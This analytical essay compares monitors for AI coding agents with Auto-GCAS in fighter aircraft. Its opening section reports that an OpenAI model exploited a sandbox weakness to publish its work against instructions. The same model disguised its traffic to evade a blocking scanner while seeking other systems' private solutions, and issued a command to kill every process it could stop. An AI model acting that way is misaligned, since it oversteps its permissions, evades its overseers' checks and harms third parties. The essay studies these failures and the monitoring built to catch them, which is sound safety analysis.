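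The model had gone through OpenAI's usual tests, but those tests didn't show the effects of its persistence. Earlier models generally stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying, so their good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would behave.

In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and published its work. The publication did no obvious damage, but OpenAI couldn't take it back. Although the company quickly closed the submission, other participants had already seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cited it.

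In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a scanner blocked the attempt, the model disguised what it was sending to get past it. The model described this as a workaround in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning. Anyone following the session could have seen the problem, but a check that examined one action at a time was easier to evade.

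OpenAI paused internal access and made four changes:

- It turned the failures it had seen into new tests.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs, and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.
- It added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false.
- It made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

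Before restoring limited access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be of low severity. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. The severity rating might have been higher if it had been based on what the command could have done.

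Several weeks after the return, OpenAI reported that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards. OpenAI did not say how many sessions this covered or what share of serious failures the monitor catches. If there had been 300 independent sessions and the monitor caught half of all serious failures, detecting none would support a serious failure rate below about 2 per cent per session.

OpenAI also made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt people less. It says this reduced unnecessary interruptions without weakening the safeguards. That may be true, but interruptions also fall when a monitor misses more failures, so checking the claim requires figures for both missed failures and false alarms.

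The case shows that a serious failure need not lead an organisation to abandon a model for good, at least when that organisation also builds the model. OpenAI could retrain the model, redesign the environment it ran in and profit from making it work. A customer that had only bought access could have done little except restrict the model or stop using it.

How much freedom OpenAI could safely give its agents remained an open question after access was restored. METR (August 2026) reported in "Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI named this incident as one reason its work on monitoring, alignment and containment had become more urgent. Because the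 break-in happened during an evaluation rather than ordinary internal work, it doesn't directly test the monitor that OpenAI had added for its long-running model.

### Ground warnings that pilots switched off

Military aviation has a longer record of both too many alerts and accepted automation. Pilots sometimes fly a properly working aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, distracted or unconscious from high acceleration. These crashes account for about half of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force data cited in Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*.

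The first remedy was a warning system that compared the aircraft's path with the terrain. It gave the pilot instructions for avoiding a collision but had no authority to act. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, credit terrain warnings, and the rules that made them compulsory, with a significant reduction in such collisions.

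Their history of the technology also cites a US defence study from 2005–06, which found that the rate of such accidents had not changed even though many ground warning systems had been added. The two findings probably concern different aircraft. An airliner close to a mountain is usually in trouble, but a fighter pilot may fly low and fast on purpose, so a warning that suits an airliner can go off needlessly in a fighter.

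Niedober and colleagues name three weaknesses of the warnings. False alarms led pilots to turn the systems off, unconscious or disoriented pilots couldn't respond, and even alert pilots might not recognise the warning or might carry out the wrong manoeuvre. Fewer false alarms would address only the first weakness, and the unchanged accident rate doesn't show how much each contributed.

The pilots who switched off their warnings fit Parasuraman and Riley's account of false alarms. Approval requests have the same weakness, but an agent that gets no reply stays stopped, while an aircraft whose pilot ignores a warning keeps flying towards the ground. More warnings could not solve that problem, so engineers gave the aircraft the authority to recover by itself.

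### Automatic recovery that pilots accepted

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control without waiting for the pilot's approval. It locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, projects its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a collision is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and gives control back once the danger has passed. Pilots can still turn the system off.

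Development of the automatic recovery system took three decades, starting in 1984. In 1997, engineers ran flight tests to find out when pilots would consider an automatic recovery a nuisance. Pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort, and rated their anxiety at that moment. The ratings showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Earlier designs had defined a nuisance by height above the ground, but the engineers found that time worked better because one rule could then serve every type of aircraft.

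Pilots would accept a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when pulling up could still clear the ground. The engineers called this interval the *nuisance budget*. It also limited how much uncertainty the system could have, because the system had to start each recovery early enough to allow for errors in the map, the sensors and the predicted flight path. If those errors had required three seconds, the engineers would have had to choose between annoying pilots and risking a crash. Better terrain maps and predictions therefore made the system both safer and less intrusive.

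Pilots responded well to the Air Force's collision avoidance system. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots and concluded that they trusted the system mainly because it had been shown to avoid false alarms. Other reasons were its reliability, a display that showed when it was about to act, and a manoeuvre that matched the pilots' own training.

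Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, asked the same group how much automation they would be comfortable with. Most chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the person what it did. Eleven of the pilots also plotted how much they trusted the system at first and after experience with it. They tended to start with too little trust for its capability and end with slightly too little.

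The Air Force extended Auto-GCAS from the F-16 to the F-35 in 2019. Wetsig counts 11 pilots and ten aircraft saved, most recently in July 2020. Hobbs and Li later counted slightly more. An expert at the Air Force laboratory that helped develop the system told Wetsig that it had "essentially solved" ground collisions for the F-16 models that carry it. The rescues are strong evidence that the system works, but a reader can't judge the expert's broader claim without also knowing how many of those aircraft still hit the ground and how often the system acted needlessly.

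The evidence on trust has a similar gap. The test pilots had helped to develop Auto-GCAS, and the researchers interviewed them before it entered regular service. Koltai and colleagues warn that this may have made the answers too positive, and that interviews can't establish what caused the pilots' trust. Squadron pilots have since praised the system. One who saw it in action told the Air Force Reserve Command that it was valuable and worked as intended, but the Air Force is unlikely to seek out dissatisfied pilots for its own articles.

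Acceptance also created a risk of overtrust. Three of the 15 test pilots said the system would change how they fly, and one said he had been more comfortable flying lower with it. Pilots disagreed about the display, in which two arrows come together as a recovery approaches. The arrows let a pilot pull up before the system does, but pilots could also use them to fly as low as possible. Other pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it, which could lead them to switch it off. False rumours also did some harm, including one that the system had failed in a crash of an aircraft that didn't carry it.

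The success of Auto-GCAS would be harder to repeat with a coding agent. Auto-GCAS contains no machine learning, detects one kind of danger and responds with one manoeuvre. Engineers can calculate the last moment at which that manoeuvre will work. A coding agent's command to delete customer records has to be stopped before it runs, and recognising the danger may depend on knowing what the user meant.

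The method used to develop Auto-GCAS transfers more easily. Its engineers measured which interruptions pilots would tolerate and made that limit a design requirement before giving the system authority to act. A software team could do the same with an automated checker. It might decide that two needless blocks a day are acceptable, then run the checker on past actions without letting it block anything. Suppose the checker catches 90 per cent of dangerous commands at a setting that would cause 20 needless blocks a day, but only 40 per cent at a setting that would cause two. Loosening the checker to meet the limit would let 60 per cent of dangerous commands through. The team would do better to give the checker more information, such as which databases are live, just as better terrain maps let Auto-GCAS wait longer before taking control.
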